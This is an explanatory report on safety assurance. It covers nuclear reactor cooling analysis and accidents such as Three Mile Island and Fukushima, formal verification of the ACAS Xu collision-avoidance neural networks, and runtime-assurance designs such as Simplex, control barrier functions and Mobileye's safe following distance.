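Regulators later allowed realistic models, called best-estimate models, as long as engineers accounted for the uncertainty in the results. French's version had 14 uncertain inputs, including the size of the break, the heat from radioactive decay and the pressure in the emergency water tanks. Engineers draw a random value for each input, run the model and record the peak cladding temperature. They do this 59 times and report the highest temperature.

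The number 59 comes from the formula for a run of passed tests, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such runs would stay at or below the highest temperature in the 59. If that temperature is below the 2,200 °F limit, they can claim with the same confidence that at least 95% of runs would meet the limit. The reactor manufacturers AREVA and Westinghouse used 59 and 124 runs, respectively. Westinghouse needed more because it made the claim for three outputs together: peak temperature, local oxidation and oxidation across the whole core.

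French checked the method by simulation. A real reactor model is too slow to run a million times, so French fitted a polynomial to 150 of its runs and used it as a fast substitute. Out of 1,000 sets of 59 runs, 37 had a highest temperature below the true 95% level, compared with the 48 that the formula predicts. The worst of them fell short by 86 °F. But when French compared the polynomial with 24 new runs of the reactor model, it was wrong by up to about 225 °F. Running the polynomial more times would never have revealed that error, just as the 59 runs cannot reveal a difference between the reactor model and the real reactor.

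The claim also depends on how engineers choose the inputs, since "95% of runs" means 95% of draws from the ranges they selected. The industry typically treats all break sizes within the range as equally likely. Experts consulted by the NRC judged that larger pipes break less often, and French found that break size affected the temperature more than any other input. Using the experts' estimate would lower the calculated temperature substantially. The industry's choice is cautious in this case, but an equally rough guess about another input could make the calculated temperature too low. Even if every input is right, the method doesn't bound the worst 5% of runs.

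### Three Mile Island: a leak too small to worry about

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the secondary cooling circuit of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

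This leak was much smaller than the pipe break in the plant's safety analysis, and the emergency pumps started automatically. But the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and the operators feared that the system was filling completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and part of it melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

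At Three Mile Island, between 44% and 63% of the zirconium in the cladding oxidised, although the hydrogen limit allows for only about 1%. In the licensing review, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not reach significant levels in the containment for weeks after a large break. In the accident, enough accumulated within ten hours to burn or explode and raise the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. The containment held, and very little radioactive iodine escaped.

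The Kemeny Commission thought it natural that regulators and industry had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was. But regulators and industry studied the break of a huge pipe so thoroughly that they came to believe they need not worry about "less important" accidents. The size of a leak was a poor guide to its danger, because a large break develops so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, while a small one leaves time for people to intervene, and they may do the wrong thing.

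Pigford disagreed with part of this account. He argued that an analysis of any break, large or small, would have predicted large amounts of hydrogen if it had assumed that the operators would cut the cooling as much as they did. More precisely, then, the false assumption was about what operators would do. Roger Mattson, an NRC director, told the commission that the agency had regarded the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of the analysis seemed conservative. It would have been conservative only if operators could never make an accident worse.

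There was already evidence that they could. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been possible, "perhaps probable", at full power. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants how operators should respond in such a case.

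### Fukushima: a wave above the design height

The tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was more severe than the one engineers had planned for. After a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on 11 March 2011, emergency power came on and was available to cool the reactors. The tsunami then flooded the site, emergency power and other vital systems failed, and three cores melted. The Japanese government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency that June gave the tsunami height used in the design as 5.7 metres and the actual height as 14 to 15 metres.

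A design-basis analysis can be correct for every wave up to 5.7 metres and still give no information about a higher one. Beyond that height, damage may increase suddenly, because water that rises above the electrical equipment can disable the main and backup systems together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The requirement to assume one extra failed component gives little protection against losing every backup at once.

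The height of the design wave was based on a judgment about which tsunamis were credible, so engineers could not have corrected it by improving their model of the reactor. They would have needed a better estimate of how often large tsunamis reach that coast and an analysis of what one would do to the plant.

### Limits that did not always keep the cladding ductile

Researchers found the third failure in the laboratory. The limits of 2,200 °F and 17% oxidation are meant to keep the cladding ductile, or able to bend without breaking. *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report* (Clifford, 2012), an NRC staff memorandum, reported research showing that cladding could meet both limits and still become brittle.

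Cladding becomes brittle because oxygen spreads into the metal. The oxide layer on the surface is only an indirect measure of this, which regulators used because both processes depend on how hot the metal gets and for how long. The researchers found three ways in which the measure can mislead:

- During normal operation, corrosion adds hydrogen to the metal. In an accident, this hydrogen lets the metal take up more oxygen, and faster, so it can become brittle before oxidation reaches 17%.
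- Oxygen can also enter from the inside of the tube, where the fuel has bonded to the cladding. Most calculations ignored this source.
- After long enough at high temperature, the protective oxide changes its crystal structure and cracks, and the metal then absorbs hydrogen and rapidly becomes brittle. In NRC tests this took about 3,000 seconds for one alloy and 5,000 or more for three others.

An accurate calculation of temperature and oxidation could not have exposed this problem, because the error was in the acceptance limits. When NRC staff checked all 104 operating reactors against revised limits, 65 met them without new analysis. The other 39 met them only after their owners made new calculations or counted the margin left by pessimistic assumptions in the old ones. The staff concluded that the reactors could operate safely while the agency changed the rule.

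The looseness that Pigford and the industry had criticised was useful here because it left room for an error nobody knew about. Clifford noted that pressurised-water reactors with realistic models generally had less safety margin than those still using Appendix K.

Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned a replacement rule, 10 CFR 50.46c, and proposed giving plants two to five years to comply once it took effect. The NRC has not put the rule into force, so the old limits still apply. In July 2026 the agency proposed a much broader revision of its regulations, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which includes requirements for fuel that breaks up and disperses during an accident. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes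 Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### What probabilities added

Analysing a bounding accident does not show how likely it is, or whether another accident deserves more attention. The AEC faced this problem in 1957, when it published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident at a large reactor. The estimated consequences were alarming, and the agency had no sound way to show how improbable they were. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give a figure. A 1965 update found even worse consequences because reactors had grown. A contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC recognised that this was unrealistic and left the update unpublished.

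In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it. The AEC refused to release it and promised a new study, which became WASH-1400, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of more than 50 people who set out to identify every important sequence of failures, from the first fault to the release of radioactivity, and to estimate the probability and consequences of each. They published their final report in 1975.

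The team used fault trees, which break a failure down into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and needs only one. If each fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. Now suppose a maintenance error also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Multiplying the two separate failure rates would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about eleven.

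Rasmussen's team found that serious accidents were more likely than most experts had believed, but that the consequences were usually smaller. Large pipe breaks, the most prominent design-basis accidents, contributed less to the risk than people had thought, while small leaks and a complete loss of electrical power contributed much more. The Kemeny Commission later noted that, by the team's figures, American reactors had run long enough by 1979 for an accident like the one at Three Mile Island to be expected. The NRC had not used those figures systematically when reviewing designs.

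The study had serious weaknesses too. A review group under the physicist Hal Lewis praised its methods in 1978 but found that it greatly understated its uncertainties and did not deal properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The study's analysts had examined only two reactors. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. A risk assessment, like a list of design-basis accidents, covers only the sequences that somebody has thought of, and the analysts had missed the one that occurred at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread the situation and turned down pumps they needed.

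The NRC has used risk assessment mainly to find gaps in the older approach. In 1988 it adopted a rule on the complete loss of alternating-current power, one of the dangers Rasmussen's team had identified. Its 1995 policy statement called for wider use of risk assessment "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach". The NRC therefore kept its pessimistic analysis of chosen accidents and used probabilities to help identify other accidents that needed attention.

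Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that the NRC approved in March 2026, goes further by making risk assessment central to safety classification and emergency planning, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. But Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that engineers still use design-basis accidents to decide which equipment counts as safety-related.

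The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal of July 2026 would define "credible" numerically. Draft guidance would sort events into "design basis" and "beyond design basis" largely by how often the initial fault occurs, and engineers could use less pessimistic assumptions to analyse the rarer group. The Commission acknowledges that applicants might then leave out some events altogether as not credible. It chose the frequency of the initial fault because estimating the frequency of whole accident sequences would typically require a full risk assessment. The accident at Three Mile Island, though, began with an ordinary pump failure, and the danger came from the events that followed it.

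## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving limits on a small neural network

Unlike a nuclear power station, a neural network is completely described by its weights, so engineers can try to prove a limit on its output for every input in a given range. They often test this approach on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

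ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to improve on the collision avoidance equipment that all large airliners carry. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and they worried this was too much for certified flight computers. They therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

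The advice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the geometry of the encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The designers allowed five values for the previous advice and nine for the time, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations.

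Each network therefore takes five numbers and calculates a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft need not turn. The other four are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong turns, at 3 degrees a second. Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

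These networks are well suited to proof because they have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. An engineer can describe a dangerous situation by giving a range for each input, which nobody can do with the pixels of a photograph. But even five inputs have far too many combinations to test exhaustively. The developers had evaluated the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that these simulations could not prove the system was free of faulty behaviour. They set out to prove ten requirements for an early prototype of the networks.

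### Two requirements as inequalities

The first requirement concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. In this situation the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

Here ρ is the distance between the two aircraft in feet, and v_own and v_int are their speeds in feet per second. The conditions on the left define the operating domain, and 1,500 is the acceptance limit.

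The third requirement concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The system must not advise "clear of conflict":

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

The angle θ is the direction to the intruder and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft, both in radians. A ψ of π means exactly opposite headings, so 3.10 allows a deviation of about 2.4 degrees from exactly opposite.

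### Splitting the problem at each unit

Each unit in the six layers adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active when the sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. If each unit were fixed as active or inactive, the network would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints, could efficiently determine whether any input breaks a requirement. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10^90.

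Katz and colleagues wrote a solver, also called Reluplex, that avoids trying most of these combinations. It searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated ranges for which the network breaks the requirement. If it rules out every counterexample, it has proved the requirement. During the search, it treats the number entering a ReLU and the number leaving it as separate variables. It lets their values temporarily break the ReLU's rule, then corrects them.

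Katz and colleagues illustrated this with a network of two units, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the solver has to find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5. The first unit must now output 0.5, but its input is still 0, so the solver raises that input, and therefore x, to 0.5. The second unit then has an input of −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. This satisfies every constraint, and the solver did not have to decide in advance which unit was active.

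If the solver has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, assuming that the unit is active in one part and inactive in the other. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable. If the range of a unit's input contains only positive values, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others.

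No shortcut of this kind can be expected to work on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues proved this by turning logical formulas into networks. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

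equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it works as a logical "or". Subtracting a value from 1 works as "not". A network that adds up n such clauses outputs n only when all of them are true, and a few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every problem in this class, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. This concerns the hardest networks, though, and a particular network may be much easier.

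### What the solver proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. The best of those five answered three questions within the four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. They then turned to the ten requirements, some of which apply to most of the 45 networks and some to only one.

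| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
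| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
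| 9. Intruder near after a weak right turn: strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The solver checked 171 combinations of requirement and network. It proved that the requirement held in 130 and failed in 36, and it ran out of time before deciding the other five.

The two refuted requirements had different consequences. For the eighth requirement, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The second requirement failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice and may do so even when the intruder is far away. These counterexamples led people to reconsider the requirement and leave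 the networks unchanged.

### Interval bounds and branch and bound

Most verifiers now start by calculating a range for every number in the network, much as timing tools use abstract interpretation to cover every possible state of a cache. The two-unit network shows how this works and why it can be loose. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1:

- The first unit's input x lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1].
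- The second unit's input −x also lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1] too.
- Their sum y therefore lies in [0, 2].

The upper limit of 2 is sound, but the true maximum is 1. Both units depend on the same x, so they can't both output 1, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the looseness. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the units swap roles and y is again at most 1. If the verifier split at x = 0.5 instead, the piece from −1 to 0.5 would still have a limit of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

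Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole input range and stops if the bound is within the acceptance limit. Otherwise, it splits the range, calculates a bound for each piece and discards the pieces whose bounds are within the limit. It keeps splitting the remaining pieces until none are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. With an acceptance limit of 1.5, the two-unit network fails the first calculation and passes after one split. With a limit of 0.9, splitting cannot produce a proof because x = 1 is a counterexample.

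Splitting the inputs works when a network has only a few. For larger networks, verifiers usually split on whether individual units are active, as Reluplex does.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A verifier can limit each unit's output with a straight line that depends on x instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two limits, x cancels out and the sum is exactly 1, so it finds the true maximum without splitting. The bound is rarely exact for larger networks, but the lines still preserve some of the connection between units that fixed limits lose.

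### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools have compared them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools had converged on this combination of linear bounds and branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

The ACAS Xu networks have become an easy test for verification tools. The 2025 competition included 186 problems about them, based on the same ten requirements, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the seven tools solved all 186, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

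A network's number of parameters (weights and similar trained numbers) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Three tools solved all 21 verification problems for a set of image-generating networks, the largest of which had 68 million parameters. Those networks had only five inputs, and each problem confined the inputs to small ranges. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also solved all 194 problems for networks used inside computer systems, with up to 37 million parameters and 308 inputs.

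Image classifiers were much harder to verify. Two of them had at most 3.8 million parameters but took 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled only 129 of 200 questions about them. The test's organisers had already removed the easiest questions, so the proportion for ordinary images would be higher. The same team also made small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. These had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classified about 60% of images correctly. The largest network entered in the competition was an older image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs.

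*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2026 event in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' speed and how well they handle larger problems.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten requirements covers a single run of a single network. In an encounter, the system updates its advice every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the inputs to the next update.

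The third requirement shows how much this leaves out. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, even the right advice comes too late. Whether they collide depends on the system's earlier advice, which this requirement does not cover.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, including the aircraft's response to the network's advice. This is called closed-loop verification. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their other assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately.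 A real system faces much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

They made the problem finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Then they worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether their advice would have led to the collision. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If they had run out of earlier states for every group, they would have proved that the system with rounding was safe.

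Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. They usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters without any rounding.

In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but it could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might have prevented this. Another case is more worrying because the system caused the danger. The aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back. Developers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

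A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The network is a continuous function of its inputs, but the way its designers measured the angle introduced a discontinuity. Bak and Tran considered this jump a likely cause.

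Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They succeeded for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, and it covers a small part of the system's full speed range, which starts at 100 feet per second. They found a collision with the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, just below the proven range.

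They also measured how well random testing would have worked by simulating 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When one was climbing or descending relative to the other, there were only about seven collisions in all 100 batches, so at least 93 batches contained none. The fastest aircraft in those collisions was flying at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 that the backward search found. Developers who ran one batch and saw no collisions could have concluded that such collisions are rare, but not that faster aircraft are safe.

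Closed-loop verification now has its own competition. Sasaki (2026) describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which concentrates on single runs of a network.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs described so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round them. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different answers from the same network. The errors are usually tiny, but ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score, so a tiny error can change the advice when two scores are almost equal.

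Rounding can also make the verifier wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, the solver measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. The 130 proofs in the table therefore depend on the assumption that rounding did not affect them.

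At the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. They scored the main part of the competition twice. When they required a counterexample to work exactly on their own computers, they counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The count rose to 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one in a million. SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling, accounted for 437 of these, and its developer does not claim that its positive results are sound. Four other tools had between 2 and 20 each, and α,β-CROWN and one other had none.

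Some of the tools gave contradictory results. For the 200 questions about the two image classifiers, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 questions. NNV's developers had added a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions, so some researchers have built tests with known answers. In one, the networks violate every requirement, but the counterexamples are hidden where the usual searches are unlikely to find them, so any claimed proof probably reveals a bug. Another turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, using a construction like the one in the proof of NP-completeness.

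Developers can also make the verifier's arithmetic safer by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its ranges still contain the true values. PyRAT's developers state that their verifier, another competitor, remains sound under rounded arithmetic, though two of its answers were still marked wrong or incomplete in the count with the tolerance. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the final calculation with exact numbers, or having the solver produce a proof that a separate program can check. A checker can be much simpler than a solver, so it is easier to get right. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

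Another possible remedy is to round the inputs, as Bak and Tran did. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so engineers can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its internal arithmetic. This works for networks of any type or size, as long as there are few inputs. Rounding usually makes control slightly worse, and the flight computer has to produce the same advice as the computer used for the checks.

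## Learned controllers: a verified fallback takes over at the edge of the safe envelope

Bak and Tran could prove only part of ACAS Xu safe over whole encounters, even though its networks are tiny. Many learned controllers are far larger, and their behaviour can change whenever developers retrain them. Engineers can instead leave the learned controller unproved and limit what it can make the machine do. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a small program between the controller and the machine checks each command and, when necessary, hands control to a simpler, verified controller while there is still time to recover. The proof covers the small program, the simple controller and a model of the machine, so it gets no harder as the network grows.

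### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast, complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, no matter how the fast program rearranges the items.

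Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution was to check only whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller that does the job well, a simple fallback that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which of them controls the machine. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

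Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the switch or the fallback, that both run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. They do not have to verify the advanced controller, which may even be a human.

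### States that are within the limits but already lost

The fallback must take over while it can still keep the machine within its safety limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Engineers distinguish the states that break no limit from a smaller set, the safe envelope, in which the machine can remain indefinitely. The safe envelope has to be an invariant set, which means that a machine that starts inside it never leaves while the fallback is in control. The largest possible safe envelope contains every state from which some sequence of available commands would keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

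For a car approaching a wall, we can work out this envelope exactly. Suppose the car can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it is safe at a distance of d metres as long as

h = 2d − v² ≥ 0.

At 10 metres per second the car needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 49 metres from the wall, h is −2 and the crash is unavoidable, although the car will not reach the wall for several seconds. If it is 60 metres away, h is 20 and the fallback can still stop it.

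A weak fallback can make the safe envelope much smaller than the permitted region. Suppose a deviation from the target grows by half at every step, the limit is 1, and the fallback can subtract at most 0.3 per step. From a deviation of 0.5, the next value is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, and the system recovers. From 0.7, the next values are 0.75, 0.825 and 0.94, and then the deviation exceeds 1. The fallback cannot recover from any state between 0.6 and 1, even though these states are within the limit, so a monitor designed to switch at 0.9 always switches too late. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, called confusing the permitted states with the recoverable ones a common error in applied runtime assurance.

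### Finding the envelope

Engineers can't write down the safe envelope of most machines in one line, but they can calculate one in advance, as we did for the car. Yang, Islam and colleagues did this with barrier certificates, mathematical proofs that a system starting in one region cannot reach another, and used the result to set the switching rule. These methods scale badly to machines with many state variables, and the envelopes they find may be far smaller than the largest possible one. Such a loose bound still keeps the machine safe, but the fallback takes over in situations that the advanced controller could have handled.

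The alternative is to test one state at a time while the machine runs. Before the machine carries out a command, the monitor predicts the resulting state and simulates the fallback from there. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and reaches a condition already proved safe, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once from the current state, which the monitor has already checked in the same way. The safe condition might be a car at rest, an aircraft circling clear of obstacles, or a spacecraft in an orbit that never approaches its neighbour.

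With this second method, the fallback doesn't need to succeed from every state, and it can even be a learned planner. If it fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last path that passed the check.

The monitor checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so it does not strictly prove that the machine stays within its limits between them. Small errors in the measured state can also grow over a long simulation. Engineers shorten the simulation by finding a larger safe region beforehand, but that region is still difficult to calculate.

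### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A switch can be abrupt. If the advanced controller keeps heading for the edge of the envelope, the machine may jump back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out its parts and makes passengers uncomfortable. Another kind of monitor changes each command only as much as safety requires. It uses the control barrier condition:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

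Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and u is the command. The barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe envelope, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set is all states where h(x) ≥ 0. The term ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h would change if the machine carried out the command. Engineers choose the function α, which must be zero when h is zero and rise steadily as h rises.

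Well inside the envelope, α(h) is large and the condition lets h fall quickly. At the edge, α(h) is zero, so h is not allowed to fall and the machine cannot cross. At every moment, the monitor searches the commands that satisfy the condition for the one closest to the advanced controller's command.

For the car, d falls at the rate v and the command u is the acceleration, so ḣ = −2v(1 + u). Take α(h) = 0.2h and a speed of 10 metres per second. The condition becomes u ≤ 0.01h − 1, which gives these limits:

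| Distance to wall (m) | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 0 | −1.0 |

At 150 metres the monitor allows full acceleration. At 100 metres the car may keep its speed but not increase it, and by 50 metres it must brake as hard as it can. With α(h) = h instead, the car could have kept its speed until 60 metres, and the monitor would have intervened later and more sharply.

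The condition guarantees safety only if the machine can always satisfy it. The car can, because full braking makes ḣ zero, which is enough anywhere in the envelope. But if engineers used the distance alone as h, its rate of change would be −v whatever the command, so the monitor could not use the condition to determine how hard to brake. Hobbs and colleagues noted that the main difficulty of the method is finding a large set in which the machine can always satisfy the condition.

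### A safe following distance

No automated car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it can do nothing to stop other drivers from hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, uses this example and proposes a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. The paper calls its model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

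They did not think test driving could provide such a guarantee. They wanted at most one fatal accident in a billion hours, a rate a thousand times lower than their figure for human drivers. A billion hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, and the developers would have to start again after changing a line of the planning software. Even driving that far without a fatal accident would not justify much confidence, because by the formula for a run of passed tests, a system with exactly this accident rate would have about a 37% chance of doing so.

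RSS instead specifies how far a car must stay behind the one in front. In the worst case it allows for, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car goes on accelerating until it responds, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The rear car must start at least this far behind:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

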